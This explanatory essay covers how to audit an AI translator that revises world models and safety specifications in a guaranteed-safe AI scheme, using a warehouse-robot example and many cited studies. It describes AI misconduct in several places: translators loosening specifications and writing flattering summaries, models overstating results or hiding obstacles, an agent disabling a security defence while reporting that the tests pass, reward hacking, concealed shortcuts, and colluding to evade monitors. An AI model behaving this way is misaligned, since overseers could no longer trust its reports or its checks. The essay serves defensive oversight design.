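A powerful AI system's plan may be too complex for any team to follow. Dalrymple hopes that people can instead check the specification and the ontology (the kinds of thing that exist in the world model), provided that both are in a formal and intelligible language. His hope rests on scientific principles and requirements being generally far simpler than engineering blueprints. For example, a day's plan for fifty warehouse robots might contain a million movements, while the rule about people fits on one line.

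He sees another advantage in having people audit only the specification while a verifier judges the plans. If people judge plans by their apparent consequences, and training rewards the plans they like, an AI system learns to produce plans that look good. Auditing only the specification removes that pressure from the planner, but the translator can still face it. People review its translations, and if engineers keep whichever ones people approve, they are selecting for translations that look good.

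ARIA is funding tools for this kind of audit. The tools are meant to point out edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, and to show where each choice in a specification came from. They should also help people put tacit requirements into words and update specifications as they learn more. A companion strand covers how the people affected by a system could deliberate over acceptable risks, and how to combine their preferences when they disagree. These are still aims, and experiments on people suggest that they will be hard to achieve.

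### How well people read formal specifications

Many researchers have assumed that people can understand a formal specification because each symbol has a definite meaning. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) examined 25 papers that claimed this kind of interpretability and found that none had tested it on anyone but its own authors. They then tested it on 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods.

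Each participant saw 30 starting positions in a game of capture the flag on a grid. Each position came with a specification for the blue team in signal temporal logic, a language for rules about measured quantities over time. The participant had to say whether every plan that met the specification would win, whether some such plan could lose, or whether no plan could meet it. The average score was 45 per cent, compared with about 33 per cent for guessing.

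A specification that permits a losing plan is the game's equivalent of a loose safety specification. Participants misjudged these specifications more often than not, although they did well on the valid ones. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Writing the rules in English or as a decision tree made no detectable difference to accuracy, though people preferred the English. Participants familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

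In a follow-up, also called *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether people judged specifications more accurately when they had to draw example routes first. The 55 participants played a similar game with only two answers, valid or invalid, so guessing would score 50 per cent. To call a specification valid, two of the groups had to draw three routes that met it and won, and to call it invalid, they had to draw one that met it and lost. Drawing routes increased the time people spent from 20 minutes to between 36 and 40. These groups scored 66 and 67 per cent, against 62 per cent for the group that drew nothing, but the difference was not statistically significant.

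One participant imagined that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. This is a good way to read a safety specification, because the reader has to consider the worst behaviour it permits. Someone who draws three winning routes could still miss a losing one that the specification allows. Hurley and colleagues suggest that a machine could show people the edge cases, but they did not test this.

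Most participants in both experiments were members of the public who were given a short tutorial and an unfamiliar game, whereas a warehouse safety engineer would know the setting much better. On the other hand, no specification in either experiment had more than 97 symbols.

Trained readers make fewer mistakes, but some of those mistakes would cause them to miss a loosening of the specification. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues began the study reported in *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) after a roboticist made an error while introducing linear temporal logic in a research talk and nobody in the audience noticed. They asked students and researchers to translate between this logic and English. From logic into English, researchers got 15 per cent of their answers wrong, and two groups of students got 23 and 24 per cent wrong. From English into logic, researchers got 28 per cent wrong and both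 groups of students got 47 per cent wrong.

Readers often mistakenly added an "always" that the formula didn't contain. The formula "if the zone is occupied, the robot is slow" restricts only the first moment unless "always" precedes it. A reviewer who supplies the missing word without noticing will approve a rule that stops applying as soon as the robot starts work.

People did better with concrete examples. When Greenman and colleagues showed participants a sequence of states and asked whether it satisfied a formula, about 11 per cent of 728 answers contained an error. These were yes-or-no questions, which are easier to guess correctly. Even so, judging one sequence is a much smaller task than working out everything a formula allows.

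Kaufman and Murali found that programmers recognised only 49 per cent of incorrect AI-written assertions, against 74 per cent of correct ones, and were about as confident in both cases. More experienced programmers did no better. An assertion counted as incorrect if it rejected some valid output, so every incorrect assertion was too strict in at least one place, and the result applies only by analogy to assertions that are too loose. The programmers also rated how completely each assertion described the program, which is a closer test of whether they notice looseness. For correct assertions, their ratings rose with the number of bugs the assertion could catch, but the correlation was a weak 0.18.

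Suppose that one translation in ten is loose, and that a reviewer does as well on translations as these programmers did on assertions. The reviewer approves 51 per cent of the loose ones and 74 per cent of the others. The share of loose translations among those approved is then

(0.1 × 0.51) / (0.1 × 0.51 + 0.9 × 0.74) ≈ 0.07

Human approval reduces the share of bad translations among those accepted from 10 per cent to about 7. Requiring a second, independent reviewer to agree reduces it to 5 per cent, but the pair would reject 45 per cent of the good translations. It is also doubtful that the reviewers would err independently, because some formulas mislead nearly everyone, and a strategic translator would look for them. For one function, only 10 per cent of programmers recognised that the incorrect assertion was wrong, while 92 per cent recognised that the correct one was right.

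Two smaller studies are more encouraging. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 people rated specifications without knowing their source, and scored the AI's about as highly as the reference versions. The AI's may have been equally good, or the raters may have missed the differences. In *From Law to Gherkin* (2025), language models turned food-safety regulations into specifications in a structured form of everyday language, and ten people assessed them. Of their 105 comments, 64 pointed out a possible problem, and every participant found at least three. People can evidently criticise a specification they can read, though a count of comments doesn't show how many problems they overlooked.

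### Approval as a routine

Approving three specifications a day is different from approving one a year. Nobody seems to have measured the difference for specifications, but there is plenty of evidence about people who supervise AI coding agents, which ask permission before running commands or changing files.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97 per cent of these requests. Most are probably harmless, so a high rate is expected, but users may miss the few that aren't. Hyrax, a software vendor, reports that testers in Anthropic's comparison caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent, while an automatic classifier caught 89 per cent. The testers blocked about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after answering fifty or more requests.

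People can also miss threats they are looking for. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed 40,000 plays of a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. About a third of the commands were threats, and the players knew they were being tested, but the average player still missed one threat in three. About 35 per cent of players caught every threat, but some of them blocked almost everything. Only 21 per cent caught every threat while blocking at most a fifth of the safe commands.

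Reviewers may also become more lenient over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written code for open-source projects. They approved 30.1 per cent of submissions in the earlier half of their reviews and 36.8 per cent in the later half. Their comments fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months. The researchers acknowledge that the AI-written code may simply have improved. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns against reading repeated approval as trust, because it may come from fatigue or the need to keep a project moving.

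What people are asked to approve seems to matter a great deal. Hyrax also reports that the users who approve 97 per cent of single requests reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans. Some may only have changed their minds about what they wanted, but the rejections suggest that users read the plans. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that the most informative displays, such as a plan or a comparison of versions, accompany the rarest kinds of approval request. For everyday requests, people often see only the raw command.

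The number of questions reviewers must answer affects safety, and the translator influences that number. If it splits variables more finely than necessary, it creates new states that reviewers must judge, and a dangerous one can come up at question 140 of 200, when reviewers may be tired. A strategic translator might do this on purpose. A translator selected for getting its revisions approved could come to do it without intending to, if tired reviewers approve more. Engineers can limit the number of questions per revision and send back any revision that exceeds the limit.

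Re-approval also needs a rule for what happens after a refusal. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it still respected the boundary. If three loose translations each have a 51 per cent chance of approval and the verdicts are independent, the chance that at least one is approved is 88 per cent.

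### When the translator writes the summary

A busy reviewer will read the summary first and perhaps nothing else. If the translator wrote the summary, it may repeat the translator's mistake. For example, a translator that confuses "occupied" with "tagged worker present" will write a formula that covers only tagged workers but describe it as "slow when the zone is occupied", which is what the reviewer hopes to read.

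Kaufman and Murali also tested explanations of the assertions. On average, adding a plain-language comment did not make the programmers more accurate, even when the comment was exact. Comments that omitted one of the assertion's conditions made them less accurate than exact comments did, and more confident than they were with no comment. A translator hiding that it had loosened a specification would more likely describe a condition that its formula lacks. The study found no significant effect from that kind of comment, but its results give no reason to expect reviewers to notice the mismatch.

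AI systems also sometimes describe their own work too favourably. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI reported on two models that tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. The models achieved 15 and 2 per cent of the human method's gain, and overstated their results in their write-ups. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that in two of its tests, its new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in its coding agent substantially reduced these omissions.

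Neither finding concerns specifications or establishes an intention to deceive. But a translator could easily meet a similar obstacle. If the revised model had no variable for "untagged person", the translator might write the rule for tagged workers, leave out the part it couldn't express, and report success.

A translator that can talk with the engineer might also persuade them to accept a faulty formula. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This too is evidence by analogy, since persuading somebody to give money differs from persuading an engineer to accept a formula. Still, a translator wouldn't have to lie to be persuasive. For example, "The sensors detect nobody in a hidden zone" is true, and it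 makes the loose map sound reasonable.

Counterexamples from another source give the reviewer specific situations to judge, not just a formula. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributes some bad approvals to prompts that show a command without its effects. For example, a short command that runs a script looks routine whatever the script contains. A formula also doesn't show its effects, and the remedy is to show reviewers a situation it would newly allow. A solver can find such a situation, and a simple program can describe it: "A shelf blocks the sensors. The robot enters at full speed. This is permitted."

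The participants in the capture-the-flag experiments had to search all the permitted plans for a bad one, and they were poor at it. If shown a counterexample, they would only have to recognise that it was bad. A description by a blind back-translator also helps the reviewer, who can compare it with the translator's account.

However, the solver has to work within the revised model. If untagged people never appear in that model, no run the solver finds will contain one. Some situations should therefore come from recordings, accident reports or the warehouse staff. The program that describes these situations should also not use the translator's labels.

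The wording of the question matters too. Siu and colleagues suggest asking people which of several specifications is valid, to counter their tendency to say yes. In the warehouse, "How fast may the robot enter a zone it can't see?" is better than "Do you approve this rule?" If the translator has a good argument for a different verdict, reviewers can hear it after recording their own.

### Which changes need fresh approval

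Reviewing every revision would exhaust people, but if the translator chose which ones they saw, they couldn't reliably check its work. Medical regulators face a similar problem with devices that contain AI, which manufacturers want to update often. In the United States, a manufacturer generally has to resubmit a device for review if a change could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, or if its intended use changes in a major way.

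Under a 2022 law, the manufacturer can instead submit a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued final guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. A plan describes the intended modifications, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those modifications without another submission. The usual rule still applies to any other change.

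A warehouse could use a similar plan. People might approve in advance any revision that only splits old states, as long as every new state keeps its old verdict and a machine has proved the no-loosening obligation. They would still review merged states, new states, altered thresholds and any change to who counts as a person. This would also save reviewers' limited attention by sparing them the routine cases.

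The comparison is imperfect because an FDA plan states beforehand the performance criteria that the updated device has to meet, while a translator rewrites the criteria. The translator can also abuse the categories by presenting "hidden" as a kind of "empty", so that a new state looks like a split and never reaches a reviewer. Someone other than the translator must therefore decide which category a revision belongs to.

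### The dispute over whether people can specify safety

Some critics think the whole effort is misconceived. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their paper, doubts that anyone will manage to specify and verify safety properties that matter. He complains that advocates use well-understood, closed settings to argue that guaranteed-safe AI is feasible, but argue that it matters because current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees. He wants to see a working demonstration. Other critics ask how a specification could forbid an AI system from exploiting human psychology, since deciding whether an argument is manipulative seems to require a complete account of human values.

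Ammann, who now runs ARIA's programme, accepts part of this. She doesn't think the approach suits chatbots, or problems that depend on what particular individuals will do. She has in mind systems such as electricity grids and supply chains, where a specification only has to define which states to avoid. AI systems with narrow abilities can look for surprising consequences of a draft specification. She adds that most approaches to AI safety face a similar gap between what people want and what they manage to express, and that many different people can at least inspect a written specification. The values that training instils in a neural network are much harder to inspect.

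For a rule about robots and people, Ammann's argument is stronger than the critics'. Nobody needs a theory of human values to say that a robot shouldn't drive fast into a place where somebody may be standing. But the reading experiments weaken her last point, because even when everyone can inspect a specification, most of those who do can overlook what it permits. The critics' doubts are also more justified when the rule is longer or its terms are vaguer.

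Dalrymple addresses the worry about manipulation by separating two stages. People should argue about what is acceptable while drafting the specification, with help only from AI assistants that are no smarter than humans. The more powerful system then has only to show that its plan meets the specification. But each revision of the world model reopens the drafting, and by then the translator may be far more capable than the original assistants. Under Dalrymple's condition, the people who approve the revision should get help from a weaker system, or from a solver that can produce a counterexample but can't argue for it.

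## Dividing the work so that the translator cannot profit

A translator that wrote the correspondence map can prove that a loose specification is faithful, and one that writes its own summary can make a loose specification sound strict. In both cases the check works, but the translator controls something the check relies on. Engineers can prevent much of this by deciding in advance which system does which job.

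### Jobs that one system should not combine

Revising a world model and using the result involves seven jobs: extending the model, proposing the map, translating the specification, stating the proof obligation, choosing scenarios, explaining the result to people, and planning under the new specification. Of the 21 possible pairs of these jobs, 18 are risky to assign to the same party.

| Jobs held by one system | Loosening this allows in the warehouse |
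|---|---|
| Extending the model, proposing the map | It describes a hidden zone as "nobody detected", so "empty" looks like the natural counterpart |
| Extending the model, translating | It defines "occupied" as "the sensors detect somebody" and then writes "slow if occupied" |
| Extending the model, planning | It gives untagged people a probability of zero, so its fastest routes pass |
| Proposing the map, translating | It maps "hidden" to "empty" and proves that permitting "hidden and fast" loosens nothing |
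| Proposing the map, planning | It counts a zone as "empty" wherever slowing down would cost time |
| Translating, planning | It leaves a gap in the formula where its best route runs |
| Any of these four jobs, stating the obligation | It picks the wording that passes every state without an old counterpart |
| Any of these four jobs, choosing scenarios | It leaves out untagged visitors |
| Any of these four jobs, explaining to people | It describes a rule about tagged workers as a rule about people |

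The same system may state the obligation, choose the scenarios and explain the result, because a system that does only those jobs gains nothing from a loose specification. Five systems are therefore enough. Stating the obligation hardly requires an AI system, since the obligation stays the same between revisions.

None of these loosenings requires a bad motive, because a system carries an honest confusion into every job it has.

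### Separate rewards

Splitting the jobs achieves little if engineers reward every system for the same result. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that resembles the pairing of translator and planner. The researchers trained a language model on programming problems in two steps. The model first wrote test cases, which earned a reward if they were valid and correct, and then wrote a program, which earned a reward for passing those tests. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, which maximises the sum of the two rewards, the model learned to write tests that all had the same correct answer, so that a trivial program could pass them. It earned high rewards, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back.

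The remedy was to stop the second reward from influencing the first step. Ordinary training favours the tests that maximise r₁ + r₂, the sum of the first and second rewards. MONA favours the tests that maximise r₁ + a₁, where a₁ is an overseer's advance estimate of how useful the tests will be. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward, but its programs did much better on the held-back tests. Farquhar and colleagues also found that the cheating can return if the overseer's approval depends on the outcome.

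Engineers should therefore score the translator on faithfulness and never on how fast the robots cross the zone. A manager who replaces the translator whenever the robots slow down is again selecting for speed, even if nobody trains anything. Even under this method, the translator can still gain by impressing the overseer, and it may have acquired goals elsewhere that this training does not remove.

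### Fresh sessions and different models

Language models can be poor judges of work they have just done. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had ten models rate the safety or correctness of actions such as changes to code. The models often rated an action more favorably when it appeared in the conversation as their own output than when a user presented it in a new conversation. In one setting, this made a model five times as likely to approve a code change that followed a malicious instruction planted in the files. Telling a model that it had written something had little effect, although *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that such labels can bias verdicts in both directions. The safest arrangement is to have the model judge the work in a new session, with no label identifying who wrote it.

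A new session doesn't change what the model finds convincing. Judges tend to score their own answers highly. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that some of these high scores may be deserved, because a strong judge's answers may be better, so it measures the bias against reference judgments of quality. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) describes how a judge can favour bad answers without recognising their source, because it marks a mistake as correct if it would have made the same one. The judges in that study overrated models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company or family.

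Using a different model as a second reviewer can help, but the evidence is modest. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by Opus 4.6 in fresh sessions found 42.7 per cent of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7 per cent. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from combining different models.

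### Checks that miss the same cases

Suppose two checks each miss 10 per cent of loose translations. If their misses are independent, both checks miss only 1 per cent. If they miss the same cases, both miss 10 per cent and the second check adds nothing. Between these extremes, when each check misses a share p and ρ is the correlation between their misses,

share that both miss = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how correlated errors are among models that judge which of two answers is better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies and were each right on 91 to 93 per cent of 400 pairs, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. If errors in checking for loose translations were equally correlated, two checks that each miss 10 per cent of them would both miss the same 6 per cent or so.

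The errors of frontier models and small open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.07. The small models were much worse judges, right on about 66 per cent of pairs. But the corresponding formula for unequal checks suggests that a frontier model and a small one would both be wrong on about 3.6 per cent of pairs, compared with 4.8 per cent for two of the frontier models. However, a small model would also reject about a third of the good translations.

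Other tasks show similar overlap. Kim and colleagues found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong on one leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with one third by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that having several models write the same program and taking a majority vote improves reliability by less than half as much as it would if their errors were independent. Measuring pairs of models may also understate the problem for larger groups. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that all 67 models failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, about twice as many as predicted by a statistical model fitted to the pairs.

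A majority vote is a poor way to use several checkers when the aim is safety. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. On 98.4 per cent of questions, at least one model was right. If a single objection sends a translation to people for review, the other checkers can't outvote one that detects a problem. People then have to review more translations, many of them harmless.

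None of these studies tested translations between world models, so engineers would have to measure the correlation themselves, using translations they had deliberately loosened. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends repeating such measurements whenever a model changes. It also warns that using several models doesn't protect against a fault in the specification they all work from.

Checks of different kinds can also share a weakness. The formal round trip and the no-loosening proof both rely on the correspondence map, and so does a scenario library expanded through it. If the map is loose, all three can fail together. Recordings of people stepping out from behind a shelf don't rely on the map, so they add more protection than a fourth check that does.

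### One revision from start to finish

In the warehouse, the first AI system extends the model and delivers it as plain data. Two others are given the sensor manuals and recordings, but not the first system's comments, and each proposes a map. One matches "hidden" to "empty" and the other leaves it undecided. A single objection is enough to reject a match, so the accepted map leaves "hidden" unmatched.

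The translator then proposes "slow if a tagged worker is present or the zone is hidden". A solver finds that this permits "untagged and fast". The engineers can safely show the translator this counterexample, because further attempts don't make a false statement provable. The translator's second proposal forbids "untagged and fast" but permits both hidden states. A machine proves that the other four states the proposal permits all have permitted counterparts in the old model, so those four pass without anyone's approval. The two hidden states stay forbidden for now.

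An AI system acting as an opponent then challenges the proof's assumptions rather than the proof itself. It earns a reward for each loosening that people confirm and loses a little for each false alarm. In the revised model, the chance of meeting an untagged person is one in a million per entry, but the gate records list several visitors a day. The opponent reports the mismatch, and the engineers have the model corrected. If both maps had labeled hidden zones "empty", the opponent could have earned its reward with a recording of somebody walking out of one. If several opponents compete, each has a reason to report a finding at once instead of saving it for the next revision.

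People now have two questions left. They permit "hidden and slow" and refuse "hidden and fast".

| Revised states | What settles them | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Empty, slow or fast; tagged, slow; untagged, slow | Proof | Permitted |
| Tagged, fast; untagged, fast | The old specification | Forbidden |
| Hidden, slow | People | Permitted |
| Hidden, fast | People | Forbidden |

The planner receives the specification only after that. The verifier uses the same stored copy, and nothing about the planner's results goes back to the translator.

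### How much an opponent can find

The translator may be more capable than any opponent the engineers trust. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong et al., 2026) tested whether a weaker model can strengthen checks against stronger models. The checks were programs that decide whether an AI agent has completed a computing task, and agents can often fool them. A "hacker" looked for a way to pass without doing the task, a "fixer" repaired the check, and the hacker attacked the repaired version, for up to 15 rounds. Both roles used GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model than the attackers in the final test.

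On 102 tasks, Claude Opus 5 fooled the checks in 69.9 per cent of attempts before the repairs and 12.1 per cent afterwards. When it could read the checking program, its success rate fell only from 99.3 to 63.1 per cent. The repairs were much less useful when Zeng and colleagues hid the check from the weak hacker, and Opus 5 then succeeded in 91.2 per cent of attempts if it could read the repaired check. The opponent should therefore see every check, and the translator should see as few as possible. But secrecy is a weak defence against a strategic translator, which may be able to guess what a check contains, whereas a no-loosening proof doesn't depend on secrecy.

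*SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) tries to prove that a programming task's description and tests contradict each other before any agent attempts the task. Agents often respond to such contradictions by cheating. In one case, an agent removed a security defence that the description required it to preserve, and reported that all the tests passed. In *SpecGuard*, one agent turns the description into a formal specification without seeing the tests, a second formalises the tests, and a third writes a connector that matches the two. Lean then checks a proof that the specification fails at least one test. If the proof holds, every program that follows the specification must fail that test too.

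*SpecGuard* altered the tests for 349 tasks so that they contradicted each task's description. Using GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a conflict in 57.0 per cent of cases and proved one in 51.1 per cent. It wrongly reported no conflict in 8.1 per cent and was inconclusive in the rest. A panel of five votes from the same model, with no formal proof, wrongly reported no conflict in 39.8 per cent, but it raised fewer false alarms on unaltered tasks (2.3 per cent against 6.0). On 22 real conflicts from public software projects, *SpecGuard* found nine, missed one and was inconclusive on twelve.

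The same design would suit a revised world model. A second system could formalise the plain-language rule about people without seeing the translator's version, and a solver could then look for a state that the translator's version permits and the second version forbids. Such a state would reveal the loophole before any planner could use it.

The connector, which does much the same job as a correspondence map, would be the weak point. Biyani and Dvijotham traced 69 per cent of 99 wrong verdicts to it and none to Lean's proof checking. They also judged that 8 of 60 successful certificates relied on weak or spurious formalisations. One model played all three parts in each run, so the agents had separate information but could still share a misunderstanding.

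### Penalising the loosening, not the admission

A translator may loosen a specification and mention it, for example in a note that the revised model has no variable for untagged people. Engineers will want to discourage the loosening, but if they penalize the translator for what it reports in such notes, it may keep loosening specifications and stop reporting it.

Google saw this happen with a model's written reasoning. In a small training run, separate from any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reports that words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent rarer, while features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them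 rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a similar run without the pressure on its reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

A note to engineers is different from private reasoning, but a similar penalty would give a translator a similar incentive. Suppose a hidden loosening earns the translator g if it survives and costs b if the opponent finds it, and the opponent finds a share d of such loosenings. If a disclosed loosening earns and costs nothing, disclosure is the better choice when

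d·b > (1 − d)·g

If the opponent finds half of the undisclosed loosenings, the penalty b only has to exceed the gain g. If the engineers also deduct g for a disclosed loosening, b has to exceed 3g. They should therefore reject disclosed loosenings without penalising the disclosure, and penalise only those the opponent finds. This works on a translator shaped by training or selection, but it may not deter one that loosens specifications for reasons unrelated to its score.

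### Undoing old restrictions

The procedure resolves nearly every doubt by forbidding something, so restrictions accumulate. If each revision rules out 5 per cent of the robots' remaining useful work, about 60 per cent is left after ten revisions. A single check can also rule out useful work. Biyani and Dvijotham estimated that blocking every inconclusive task as well as every detected conflict would catch about 92 per cent of the altered tasks but hold back about 24 per cent of the sound ones.

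Some of the restrictions will be mistakes. Suppose one translation wrongly forbids "untagged and slow". If the next revision has to be no looser than that translation, a machine will reject the correction as a loosening. Engineers can avoid this by comparing each new specification with the original instead of the latest version. Let C be the map from the current model all the way back to the original one. Let D be the states that people have approved since, and N the states they have since decided to forbid, both expressed in current terms. The nth specification then has to satisfy

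Qₙ ⊆ (C⁻¹(P) ∪ D) \ N

The correction passes because the original permitted "occupied and slow" and nobody has ever decided otherwise. Prohibitions that people chose stay in force through N.

Tests for excessive strictness help too. Zeng and colleagues accepted a repair only if a reviewing model approved it, known honest solutions still passed, and a fresh agent could still solve the task. Without those safeguards, Opus 5's success at honest work fell from 91.2 to 71.2 per cent. The fresh agent caught one repair that let all 11 known solutions pass but excluded a file that a new, equally honest solution needed. In the warehouse, engineers could replay ordinary deliveries under each new specification and ask a fresh planner to complete others.

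Permitting something that the original specification forbade, or that people have refused, actually loosens the specification and needs a separate process. Suppose the staff want robots to drive fast past one shelf at night, when the doors are locked. The staff, not the translator or the planner, should make the request, and they should make it separately from any revision of the model. They would supply door records and camera footage, and the opponent would attack the proposal before people decided. The permission should cover only that shelf and those hours, and lapse after a fixed time or whenever a revision changes a variable it mentions. If nobody renews it, the robots go back to driving slowly past the shelf.

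### If the systems cooperate

Separate AI systems might still help one another. Khullar and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that powerful systems could coordinate to evade monitoring, for instance by not reporting an action they recognise as the work of a copy of themselves. If the opponent preferred the translator's success to its own reward, dividing the jobs between them would achieve much less.

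The translator and its opponent would find it harder to cooperate if they came from different developers, exchanged only formal files and had opposing rewards. Engineers can also test the opponent by secretly loosening some of the translated specifications themselves and counting how many of these changes it reports. A good score is much less reassuring if the opponent can tell the engineers' changes from the translator's.

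Engineers who suspect that the models are cooperating should rely less on the models' agreement and more on machine-checked proofs and on measurements that no AI system schedules or records. They should also have people, not an AI system, decide whether to accept the map. For a large model, this would be slow, and people could check only a sample of the map.
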